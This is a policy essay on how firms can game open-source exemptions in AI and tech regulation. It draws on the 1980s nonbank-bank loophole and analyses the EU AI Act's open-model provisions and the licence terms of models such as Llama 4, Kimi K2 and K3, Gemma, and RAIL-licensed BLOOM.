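The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that own banks. It limited their ability to buy banks in other states and kept them out of most other kinds of business. These restrictions depended on how the Act defined a bank. The definition was first based on an institution's charter, but in 1966 Congress based it on what the institution did instead, and in 1970 it added a second activity to the test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FRS v. Dimension Financial Corp* (1986) quotes the resulting definition of a bank as an institution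 that "accepts deposits that the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand" and also "engages in the business of making commercial loans".

An institution that gave up either activity was no longer a bank under the Act. A company that mainly wanted to serve households could give up business lending and still offer checking accounts and personal loans. A company that wanted to lend to businesses could replace its checking accounts with NOW (negotiable order of withdrawal) accounts. Customers used these much like checking accounts, but had no legal right to their money on demand because the institution could require notice before a withdrawal, though it seldom did.

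People called these institutions "nonbank banks". A bank holding company could use one to expand into another state, and a company outside banking could own one without coming under the Act. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch, the retailer J.C. Penney and the conglomerate Gulf & Western were entering the field. Dimension Financial, a subsidiary of a Kansas savings and loan association, applied to open 31 nonbank banks in 25 states. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator that favoured nonbank banks, had given preliminary approval to hundreds, though preliminary approval did not mean that a bank had opened.

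The Federal Reserve, which administered the Act, tried to close the gap by reinterpreting both halves of the definition. Its regulation counted any deposit that customers could withdraw on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts. It also expanded "commercial loans" to include buying certificates of deposit and similar instruments. Dimension challenged the regulation, and the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1986. The Act referred to a legal right to withdraw, which a bank's habit of paying promptly does not give the customer.

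The Act also authorised the Federal Reserve to "prevent evasions", as a Justice Department brief notes. But when the holding company U.S. Trust asked to let its Florida subsidiary take demand deposits and make consumer loans, the Federal Reserve said it felt "constrained" to approve, according to GAO.

Congress closed most of the gap in the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, seventeen years after it had added commercial lending to the definition of a bank. The amended definition covers any bank with federal deposit insurance, whether or not it makes commercial loans, and keeps a two-part test for institutions without that insurance. This definition is harder to avoid because few institutions that want the public's deposits can do without insurance, whereas some firms had easily given up commercial loans.

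Companies that already owned nonbank banks could keep them under restrictions that included a limit on growth. Congress also left exceptions, notably for industrial loan companies, a type of lender that a few states charter. The car maker BMW has used that exception to own an insured bank in Utah.

Nonbank banks are the closest parallel to the partial release of an AI model. The drafters of the Act had assumed that a bank would both take deposits and make commercial loans, but firms chose to do only one. An AI developer can similarly publish a model's weights while withholding the training data and code.

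Drafters should check what happens if a firm drops one item from a list joined by "and", because the effect depends on whether the list describes who must obey the law or who is exempt. The bank definition described who had to obey and listed two activities, so a firm could escape the law by dropping either one. In an exemption, a longer list makes it harder to qualify. For example, if a law exempts only developers who publish a model's weights, training code and documentation, a developer who withholds the code does not qualify.

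The same danger arises if the law says that developers lose the exemption when they withhold the training code and charge for access. A developer could then withhold the code, give the model away and remain exempt. If either act is supposed to end the exemption, the drafter has to write "or". The list of what a developer must publish can contain the opposite mistake. If it requires "weights or training code", a developer could publish the code and keep the weights private.

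Even a list with "and" in the right place lets a developer supply a part in name only. A NOW account worked much like a checking account but lacked the legal feature that would have brought it under the Act. A developer seeking an exemption would do the opposite and provide the required part without making it useful, for instance by publishing some training code but not the settings needed to run it. The condition on what developers must publish should therefore specify what an outsider must be able to do with each part.

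## Deciding which duties to waive for open models

Before a legislature writes the conditions of an exemption, it has to decide which duties to waive. That decision depends on why it wants an exemption, and it might have any of three reasons.

A government might want more open models and offer lighter rules as a reward for publishing them. It might consider some duties redundant because anyone can already look up what a closed developer would have to report. Or it might consider some duties impossible to meet, as when a law requires a volunteer project to monitor users it has no contact with.

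Whether a company is gaming an exemption depends on why the legislature created it. Suppose a large company publishes a model's weights with a short user guide but keeps its test results private. If the legislature wanted more models in public hands, the release serves that purpose. If it wanted to remove duplicate paperwork, the company has escaped a duty to report results that are not public. If it wanted to spare developers who cannot comply, the company should not have benefited, since it could easily have written the report.

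### What the EU AI Act waives

The Act has separate open-source provisions for AI models and for AI systems, which are products that people use, such as chatbots built on a model.

Article 2(12) looks like the most generous exemption, but it waives very few duties. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, like some systems used in policing, or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 makes providers tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and mark generated content as artificial. The systems that remain covered carry nearly all of the Act's duties. Osborne (2025) writes in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the exempt systems, such as spam filters, had no duties to begin with. This is almost right, but Article 2(12) does lift the small duty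 in Article 4, which requires every provider to support its staff's understanding of AI.

There may be a larger gap at the edge of the high-risk category. A provider that builds a system for a listed sensitive use, such as in the courts, can conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must then record its reasoning and register the system. Read literally, Article 2(12) excuses an open system from both steps, because its provider has already decided that it is not high-risk. A court might well reject this reading, since the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, treats the written record as a duty of any provider that reaches this conclusion.

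The exemption relevant to model developers is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). It covers general-purpose models that developers release free of charge under a free and open-source licence, provided they also publish the weights and information on architecture and usage. It does not cover models with systemic risk. Qualifying developers are exempt from three duties but must still meet the rest.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's provider | For a qualifying open model | Does an open release supply the same thing? |
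|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Partly: the architecture, but not how the developer trained and tested the model |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Waived | Mostly, except for information on training data |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Waived | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Kept | No |
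| Publish a summary of the training content | Kept | No |
| Cooperate with the Commission | Kept | No |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the waivers, both taken from recital 102 of the Act's preamble. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, which would justify rewarding them. The second is that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent, which would make the paperwork redundant. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

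The Commission also explains that two duties still apply to open models because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training", or how the developer complied with copyright law. Recital 104 gives the same reason, which is a good one, but it also applies to much of what the Act waives. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the training process, the data used for testing, the computing resources and the energy consumption, which nobody can read from a model's weights either. If a duty should remain whenever openness does not serve the same purpose, the Act should have kept much of the documentation duty.

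Neither of the Commission's reasons fits the waiver of the duty to appoint an EU representative. A representative checks and stores the technical documentation, so waiving the documentation removes part of the job. But the authorities can also contact the representative instead of the developer. A developer outside the EU must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, and if it publishes neither, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has no one in the EU to contact about it.

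Waiving the duty to inform downstream firms deprives them of relatively little, because the developer must still publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the means of building it into a product. But the firms that lose the remaining information are the ones the exemption is supposed to help. A small company that builds on an open model has no right to know where the training data came from or how the developer selected it, beyond what the public summary contains, though it would have that right if it had bought access to a closed model.

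Open Future, a European think tank, made a similar complaint in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), just after negotiators agreed on the Act. It argued that well-run open projects already produce this sort of documentation and could easily meet the duties, so waiving the duties did little for those projects but let other developers publish models with less documentation than closed ones. It recommended dropping the exemption for models and keeping the one for systems.

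### What changed in 2026

Legislators did not take that advice in 2026 either. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6). Amendments to two other parts of the Act did affect open developers.

One is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article exempts suppliers of open-source "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models". The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, did not mention models in the list of things that trigger the duty. The amendment added "AI model" to that list but did not change the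 list of exempt items.

This may have created a problem for small open models that are not general-purpose, such as one that only transcribes speech. Such a model probably still counts as an exempt component, because the exemption would have little reason to exclude general-purpose models if no model could be a component. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page also lists models among "AI components". But the article now names models and components separately in one sentence and exempts only components in the next. A provider that wants a written agreement from a volunteer developer could argue that models were deliberately left out of the exemption.

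Article 25(4) also limits what the developer of an open general-purpose model gains from Article 53(2). If another firm builds the model into a high-risk system, the developer must agree in writing to supply information, even though Article 53(2) waives the general duty to inform firms that build on the model. It is unclear how this will work when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer. The question will become practical in December 2027, when the amended Act's duties start to apply to the first group of high-risk systems.

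The other change is to Article 5, which now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the bans apply from 2 December 2026. The exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, so the bans apply to open systems too.

### Three designs

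A blanket exemption lifts every duty from anyone who publishes openly, which suits a legislature that wants to reward openness. It is easy to explain, and a small developer can rely on it without hiring a lawyer. But it also waives duties unrelated to openness and gives firms the strongest incentive to qualify only on paper. Article 2(12) is written as a blanket exemption, but its exceptions remove nearly all of its value.

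A legislature that only wants to avoid duplicate work can waive the duties that openness already fulfils. If the waived duties exactly matched what developers had made public, nobody could game the exemption, because a developer would have to publish the information to be excused from filing it. The EU's exemption for models is based on this idea but applies it only partly. A better version would let developers either file the documentation with the authority or publish it. An open developer that had already published a description of its training and testing would have nothing more to do, but one that had published only weights would still have to supply the rest. Some open developers would therefore have to write more than they do under the present Act.

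The remaining option is to give each duty to whoever can perform it. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should follow an actor's "actual knowledge and control", because many laws wrongly assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can supervise its use. His European example is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. The Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations (typically foundations) that support open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the heavier duties fall on companies that sell products containing the software. A company that moved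 its code into a foundation would still have a manufacturer's duties for anything it sold.

The AI Act's new bans on sexual images apply whether or not a system is open. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to produce such images, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much control the provider has over the system. The European Parliament and Council expect that a provider that runs its system through a website might track and report misuse. They also say that the corrections they demand after release should take account of how the provider distributed the system, including as open source. A firm that publishes its weights may therefore have less to do after release.

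Control is harder to define than openness. If a duty also depends on what a developer actually knows, the developer has an incentive not to test its model for dangerous uses. The duty should therefore depend on what the developer could reasonably have known.

The principle is also less lenient than open developers might expect. A developer's loss of control over published weights is a good reason to waive duties to monitor users or recall a faulty version. But an open developer has as much control as a closed one while training and testing a model. It chooses the data, runs the tests and can record what it did. The AI Act waives some of this documentation, although only the developer could write it. Lack of resources might excuse a small project, but the smallest mostly fall outside these duties anyway. Under the Commission's guideline, a general-purpose model takes more than 10²³ arithmetic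 operations to train, roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

### A licence as a proxy for control

Slater's main example is from California, where the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account. The operating system must then send each app the user's age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they have central accounts, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, are made by volunteers or small non-profits and have no central accounts. Open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving people in California.

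Legislators responded with a revised bill. According to Slater, its definition of an operating-system provider now excludes entities that distribute an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own age-signal legislation.

A firm could exploit this exclusion because it depends on the licence, although Slater presents it as matching duties to control. A company could sell laptops with an openly licensed operating system and still require every buyer to create an account on the company's servers. It would be able to send age signals, but the exclusion would still apply to it. The licence is a proxy for having no central control, which works well for volunteer Linux projects but not for this company.

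Some products are only partly open. Android has an open-source core, but most Android phones come with proprietary Google software on top. If an open licence on the core were enough, a phone maker could claim the exclusion for a product that no customer may freely copy. The drafter can prevent this by requiring the open terms to cover the whole product the consumer receives. The exclusion should also apply to the product, not the company. Otherwise, a company with one small open-source application might claim that it no longer counted as an operating-system provider.

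The exclusion is probably not worth pursuing for most large companies. Apple would have to let competitors copy and modify iOS to avoid adding an age question to an account system it already runs. But a company whose operating system is nearly all open might need to change only a few licence terms.

### When a firm will reshape its release

Apple's position illustrates a general condition. A firm has a reason to reshape its release when

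V > C

where V is what the avoided duties are worth to the firm and C is the cost of the cheapest change that qualifies. V includes the staff time and fees that the firm saves, and also anything it would prefer not to disclose. C includes lost sales as well as the cost of the work. The change is gaming only if it also fails to give the public what the exemption was for.

This invented example has three firms and two possible exemptions. The smaller exemption waives some paperwork and is worth €50,000 to each firm. The larger one also waives safety testing and outside audits, and is worth €2 million to each firm.

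| Firm | Cheapest qualifying change | Cost | Thin exemption (€50,000) | Generous exemption (€2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Drop a licence clause that bars large companies from using its published model | €20,000 | Makes the change | Makes the change |
| Birch | Publish the weights of a model so large that hardly anyone else can run it | €400,000 | Stays closed | Makes the change |
| Cedar | Publish weights that its customers could run instead of paying | €8 million | Stays closed | Stays closed |

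Either exemption is enough to make Aster publish its model, and the public gains because more companies can use it. Birch publishes only under the generous exemption. It games the rule by escaping testing and audits in return for a download that is useless to nearly everyone. People would most like to have Cedar's model, but even €2 million is far too little to make Cedar publish it. In this example, making the exemption more generous attracts only the firm that games it.

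A thin exemption is safe from gaming here only because the conditions are strict. If the law accepted training code in place of weights, and Cedar could tidy up and publish its code for €30,000, Cedar would qualify under both exemptions. The drafter can therefore discourage gaming by waiving fewer duties or by raising the cost of the cheapest qualifying change. Raising the cost works better if the extra money goes toward giving the public something useful.

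Firms may also be unsure whether they qualify. If q is the chance that a regulator later rejects the claim, and F is the fine, the change is worth making when

(1 − q)V − C − qF > 0

A firm whose claim fails has to perform the duties, has already paid for the change and also owes the fine. With a fine of €1 million, Birch would still claim the generous exemption unless it thought the chance of rejection was above 53%. Aster would give up on the thin exemption once that chance reached just under 3%. Vague conditions backed by heavy fines can therefore deter a nearly open developer with little to gain at a much lower risk of rejection than it would take to deter a firm with a lot to gain.

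### Whether the EU exemption is worth gaming

The published estimates for the AI Act are of little help in setting realistic values for V. The figures that Yew and colleagues cite come from studies mostly about high-risk systems, whose providers need risk management, detailed records and, in some cases, an outside assessment. The open-source exemption waives none of these duties for high-risk systems. The estimate of 17% of development costs also predates the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Using these numbers as the value of being open would greatly exaggerate how tempting the exemption is.

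The waived duties are probably worth much less. A company that has trained a general-purpose model already knows how it did so, and if it has business customers, it will have written instructions for them. The exemption saves it the work of assembling the documents and keeping them current, plus a representative's fee if it is based outside the EU. One might therefore object that the exemption saves too little for companies to bother exploiting it.

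The objection is convincing for firms like Cedar. No company will give away a model that earns millions just to avoid some paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models anyway, and the duties that copyright holders care most about still apply.

It is weaker for firms that already publish their weights, because they may be able to qualify at almost no cost. Some would have to loosen a licence first, which would be a welcome result. Others already meet every condition and can stop writing documentation, or never start. This is hardly gaming, since they have changed nothing to qualify, but the public gets less information about models that would have been open anyway. Open Future's complaint applies here and may describe the exemption's most common effect.

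A developer's wish for secrecy could also raise V above the cost of the paperwork. The authorities must keep technical documentation confidential, but a developer may still not want to create a detailed record of its training data and methods that they could request, especially if it expects to be sued over copyright. The public summary of training content reveals some of the same information in less detail. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules, so escaping them is worth more than it was in the Act's first year. The size of the increase will depend on how often the Commission asks for the documents.

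The exemption may also become more valuable over time. Once a law defines an open model, a later legislature can attach new benefits to the same definition, such as relief from liability or preference in public contracts. V would then rise while C stayed the same. Conditions that were strict enough when the exemption was worth €50,000 may be far too loose when it is worth €2 million, so anyone who adds a benefit should recheck the conditions.

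## Writing the licence condition

A developer can meet a licence condition without changing its model, by editing the licence that accompanies the download. A few sentences in that licence can also withdraw much of the freedom that publishing the weights appeared to grant. Whoever drafts the regulation's licence condition therefore has to decide which terms an exempt developer may include.

### How a published model stays under its maker's control

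Someone who has a copy of a model's weights may still need permission to use them. Developers usually claim copyright in the weights and set out in a licence what other people may do with them. A restrictive licence can allow nearly everyone to use the weights except the few firms that could take business from the developer.

Under the licence that the Chinese company Moonshot AI attached to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, anyone can download the weights, and a bank can run the model internally for free. But a firm that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. That figure counts all their revenue, so a cloud company that earns $30 million, almost none of it from AI, still has to negotiate. Interconnected, a blog on technology policy, calls the threshold "comically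 low" and expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue of companies that host K3.

Control over hosts matters because K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and few people own machines that can run it, so most will use it through a company that does. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted seven providers selling access on one marketplace when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price. The matching prices could reflect their agreements with Moonshot or similar running costs. But under an unrestricted licence, any host could have undercut Moonshot without paying it anything.

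Since Llama 2, Meta's licences for its Llama models have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the models. Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals. Very few companies are that big, but they include the ones best placed to compete with Meta.

### The four rights

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies for the AI Act's exemption only if its licence grants all four required rights.

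- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The developer may take reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The developer guarantees that it will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. It may still require credit, and it may require people who pass the model on to do so under the same or comparable terms.
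- **Modification.** Anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution.** Anyone can pass on the model or an altered version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the developer. They can generally put their altered version under different terms, even closed ones.

The guidelines then give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence. Three of them restrict use: a limit to non-commercial or research purposes, a restriction that applies above a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The other is a ban on redistributing the model.

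All four leave the weights free to download, which is why a condition about weights alone would miss them. A research-only licence is useless to the small firms that the exemption is supposed to help. If nobody may redistribute the model, its developer remains the only source and can stop supplying it at any time. User thresholds and separate commercial licences let a developer give the model away while it is finding an audience, then charge whoever makes a success of it. (Free academic use combined with paid commercial use also breaches the Act's separate condition on payment.)

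The one exception is that a licence may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular kinds of user.

### Testing real licences

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) grants a free worldwide licence to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Its second section withholds these rights from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release. Such a company must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. The threshold counts users of everything the company and its affiliates offer, so a social network with 800 million users would need permission even for an internal tool with ten users.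 This condition is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold.

The Llama licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which denies the licence's rights in multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. That exclusion alone means the licence fails on the rights of access and use. Yet according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere can build a product on the same models and sell it in the EU. A French start-up could lose French customers to an American competitor whose product is built on a model the start-up has no licence to use.

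The use policy's ban on operating critical infrastructure is more likely to survive. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The ban might count as a proportionate safety term because it applies to every company and a mistake in managing the grid could endanger the public. Meta has presented Llama as open source in its announcements, but in its FAQ it more accurately calls the licence a "bespoke commercial license".

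Kimi K3 fails because large hosting firms need a separate agreement. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, is a closer case. K2 came out in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text, with an added paragraph requiring any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This licence probably passes, because nobody needs permission and the guidelines allow developers to require credit. But the guidelines also disqualify use restrictions triggered by user numbers, and a large company may regard displaying a rival's name as more than a credit. The licence's vagueness is also a problem. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked on an Open Source Initiative mailing list whether the duty would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean data for training a different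 model.

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, adds limits on how a model may be used to an otherwise open licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives surveillance and generating misinformation as examples of prohibited uses. BigScience released BLOOM under a RAIL. Whether a RAIL meets the licence condition depends on which uses it prohibits. A ban on unlawful mass surveillance protects fundamental rights and is fairly easy to apply. A ban on misinformation is more doubtful because the Commission wants objective criteria and people disagree about what counts as misinformation.

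RAIL licences also require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the restrictions. Otherwise, a user could escape a ban by getting a copy from someone who had dropped it. But under the Commission's paragraph on distribution, people should be free to release altered versions under different terms. The exceptions it mentions include credit and share-alike terms, but not safety terms. On a strict reading, the guidelines let a developer impose a safety restriction but not require others to keep it in altered versions.

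Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still govern Gemma models released before 2026, resemble a RAIL but give the developer more power. Users must pass the restrictions on, even to models trained to imitate Gemma. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. Few licences let the developer act on its own belief that a breach has happened. Google can also terminate the licence for a breach, as is common, and the user must then delete every copy.

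Plain MIT and Apache 2.0 licences grant all four rights. They require people who redistribute the model to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices, which the guidelines allow.

The guidelines describe licence terms but don't name specific licences, so these verdicts are interpretations of the text. A model whose licence passes must still meet the exemption's other conditions.

| Licence | Terms that matter most | Likely verdict |
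|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | Companies with over 700 million users need permission; EU developers get no rights in multimodal models | Fails |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting firms with over $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement | Fails |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Very large products must display the model's name | Probably passes |
| RAIL | Bans on listed harmful uses, which users must pass on | Depends on the list |
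| Older Gemma terms | Similar bans, plus a right to restrict use remotely | Doubtful |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT, unmodified | Licence text and notices must stay with copies | Passes |

### A competitor ban written as a safety term

The guidelines are hardest to apply where they allow safety terms. Paragraph 80 rules out every restriction on use except credit and share-alike terms, but paragraph 84 lets developers prohibit dangerous uses. The sensible reading is that paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80. But the Act contains no such exception, so a court could reject that reading. A developer like BigScience would then lose the exemption because it tried to prevent misuse.

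If the exception stands, it can be abused. Suppose a company called Damson publishes a model and also sells access to it. Damson wants to stop other firms from hosting the model, but an open ban on competitors would disqualify its licence. It writes this instead:

> To prevent misuse at scale, no one may offer the model to the public as a hosted service unless Damson has certified the service's safety controls.

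The clause doesn't mention competitors or money, and a popular hosted service could spread misuse. But Damson can take a year to answer a rival's application, or certify only firms that agree to share their revenue. Kimi K3's licence already exempts use through Moonshot's "certified inference partners", though Moonshot presents this as part of a commercial arrangement, not as a safety measure.

Damson's clause should fail the Commission's proportionality test. Someone who runs the model privately needs no certificate, and nobody watches what they do with it, whereas a host can log requests and cut off customers who abuse the service. The clause therefore restricts only the users who are easiest to supervise. Paragraph 84 also refers to dangerous "applications or domains", and hosting is neither of these but a way of delivering a model.

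Damson might instead forbid anyone to train another model on its model's outputs, and justify the ban by saying that the new model might lack the original's safeguards. According to Meta, the licences for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models contained a similar ban, but since Llama 3.1 it has allowed the practice if developers credit Llama. Damson's ban would do little for safety, because a licence that grants the right to modify already lets people retrain the weights directly, which can remove the safeguards with much less effort. The ban would be far more effective at stopping competitors from using the model to improve their own.

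A good way to expose a disguised term is to check whether it fits the danger it is supposed to address. Llama's user threshold, for instance, is indefensible as a limit on misuse at scale because it is based only on user numbers in the month before the release. A company that reaches 700 million users a year later keeps all its rights.

Drafters could also require the developer to obey its own safety terms. This would stop a developer from forbidding others to offer medical advice while selling a medical chatbot itself, but a developer could still ban a business it has no interest in. For example, a company that earns its money from advertising could prohibit paid assistants, calling them a danger to vulnerable users, and would comply because it doesn't sell any.

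A developer could also use user verification to shut out competitors, by asking for identification and then leaving their requests unanswered. This is less useful if the licence also grants a real right to redistribute, since a rival can get the model from anyone who already has it. Redistribution also makes verification weak as a safety measure, and a developer may respond by requiring everyone who passes on the model to verify recipients too, so that verification controls the whole supply. A drafter who allows verification should require the developer to publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons for refusing. Personal data collected for verification must also be used only for security, because the Commission treats other data collection as a form of payment.

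The guidelines also leave it unclear whether a developer can use safety to justify a term that they list as disqualifying. For example, a developer might limit its model to research "until we understand the risks", without setting an end date. The law should state that safety cannot justify any of the listed terms. A developer that honestly believes its model is too dangerous for general use could still restrict it, but should then have to complete the same paperwork as developers without the exemption.

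A condition that closes these gaps might read as follows:

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment or further permission. It may require credit and may require copies to carry the same terms. It may prohibit a use only if it names the use and the serious harm that the prohibition would reduce. The prohibition must bind the developer too and must not change after release. It must not depend on the developer's approval or on the user's size, location or line of business.

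BLOOM could meet this condition if its list of banned uses were specific enough, but Damson's certification clause would not. The last requirement is there because Llama's licence and the older Gemma terms each incorporate a policy that the company hosts on its website and could later edit. Someone would still have to judge whether a harm is serious and whether a ban would reduce it.

### A list, a test or an outside body

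The AI Act uses a test based on rights, which works even against licence terms that nobody has thought of yet. If a restriction prevents some people from using the model, it does not matter how the developer words it or what the licence is called. The drawback is uncertainty, which can deter a nearly open developer like Aster in the earlier example. The tension between paragraphs 80 and 84 may deter a small developer without a lawyer.

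A list of approved licences removes most of this doubt. A developer that uses Apache 2.0 knows its licence qualifies, and an official can check the claim in minutes. But the official has to compare the full text, not just the name. K2 had a "modified MIT" licence, and Duan points out that other models have come with modified licences too. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, gives Moonshot's version its own entry, so software can tell it apart from the original.

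A developer could also attach an approved licence to the weights and make users accept separate terms of service before downloading them. The list therefore needs the words "and no further terms". The list also needs regular updates, or developers with a good new licence will have to wait, as hemp sellers did for the FDA's lists.

The legislature could instead rely on an outside body such as the Open Source Initiative, which has reviewed software licences for decades and publishes the ones it approves. Few regulators have that experience. It has also been willing to contradict a large company. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the initiative has openly said Llama's licence fails its definition of open source on several counts.

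However, relying on the Initiative's definition would also determine whether exempt licences can include safety terms. According to SiliconANGLE, Llama's ban on use in critical infrastructure conflicts with the definition, as does its user threshold. Open-source licences traditionally allow use for any purpose, so RAIL licences, including BLOOM's, would fail too. A legislature might accept this, but it should make the decision itself. It should also refer to a particular version of the definition. Otherwise the Initiative, a private organisation, could change who qualifies for the exemption by revising the definition, and firms that stand to gain would have a reason to influence the revision. The Initiative's separate definition for AI covers training data as well as licences, which makes it a much stricter condition.

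The best arrangement is probably to test which rights a licence grants and to keep a short list of licences that qualify automatically. The list would include unmodified MIT, Apache 2.0 and a few similar licences, which would give most honest developers certainty. Anyone with a different licence could qualify by showing that it grants the four rights. The Open Source Initiative could advise on additions to the list, and the regulator would decide.

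### Labels without licences

All of these options assume that a model comes with a licence. Jewitt and colleagues found that many models come with only the name of one. They use the term "permissive washing" for when a developer labels something as free to use but leaves out the legal text and notices that the label refers to. This is a different problem from the restrictive terms in Llama's licence.

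Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1.9 million models listed in August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They kept models that at least one user had liked, along with the models these were built on, and looked for links to training datasets and to software projects that used the models. This produced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. The chains included 6,664 different models. In 28,724 chains, the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, another permissive licence. The researchers then used software to search the files for at least 90% of the licence's text and for a copyright notice.

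| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and a notice. One language model that 907 applications in the sample relied on was labelled Apache 2.0 but had no licence text. Even when a model had both, applications kept the notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links, or about 6%.

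The gap between models and applications suggests carelessness more than deceit. The applications came from GitHub, a site for sharing software, where developers customarily include a licence file. On Hugging Face, they usually enter only the licence's name in the model's description. The word "washing" implies an intention that the study did not measure. The sample is also unusual, because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and a model without a known dataset could not be part of a chain. The search method found 93.6% of what a full scan of the files would have found, so it missed too little to explain an absence of more than 95%.

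The legal effect of omitting the licence text is less clear. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the text, some uses may fall outside the licence and revert to ordinary copyright, under which only the owner may copy the work. But they note that they are not lawyers, and a court might well treat a clear "MIT" label as permission. They also cite the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile. An exemption should still count such restrictions, because a cautious firm will obey a term that might be enforceable.

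Requiring the full licence text with no grace period would exclude most of the models in this sample over a missing file. It would be better to require the text but give developers, say, thirty days to add it after someone points out the omission. The law could also hold developers to their labels, so that anyone who claims the exemption for an "Apache 2.0" model is bound by that licence whether or not the file is there. Users could then rely on the label, and a developer who had claimed the exemption could not later sue them for uses the licence permits.

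### Why firms change their licences

If the exemption worked as an incentive, some developers would have loosened their licences to qualify. Two large companies did loosen them in 2026, but there is no good evidence that the exemption was the reason.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, after using its own more restrictive terms for every earlier Gemma model. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and that a standard licence saves them from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". It does not mention the AI Act. The change came four months before the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models, which is consistent with a legal motive but equally consistent with a wish to attract developers.

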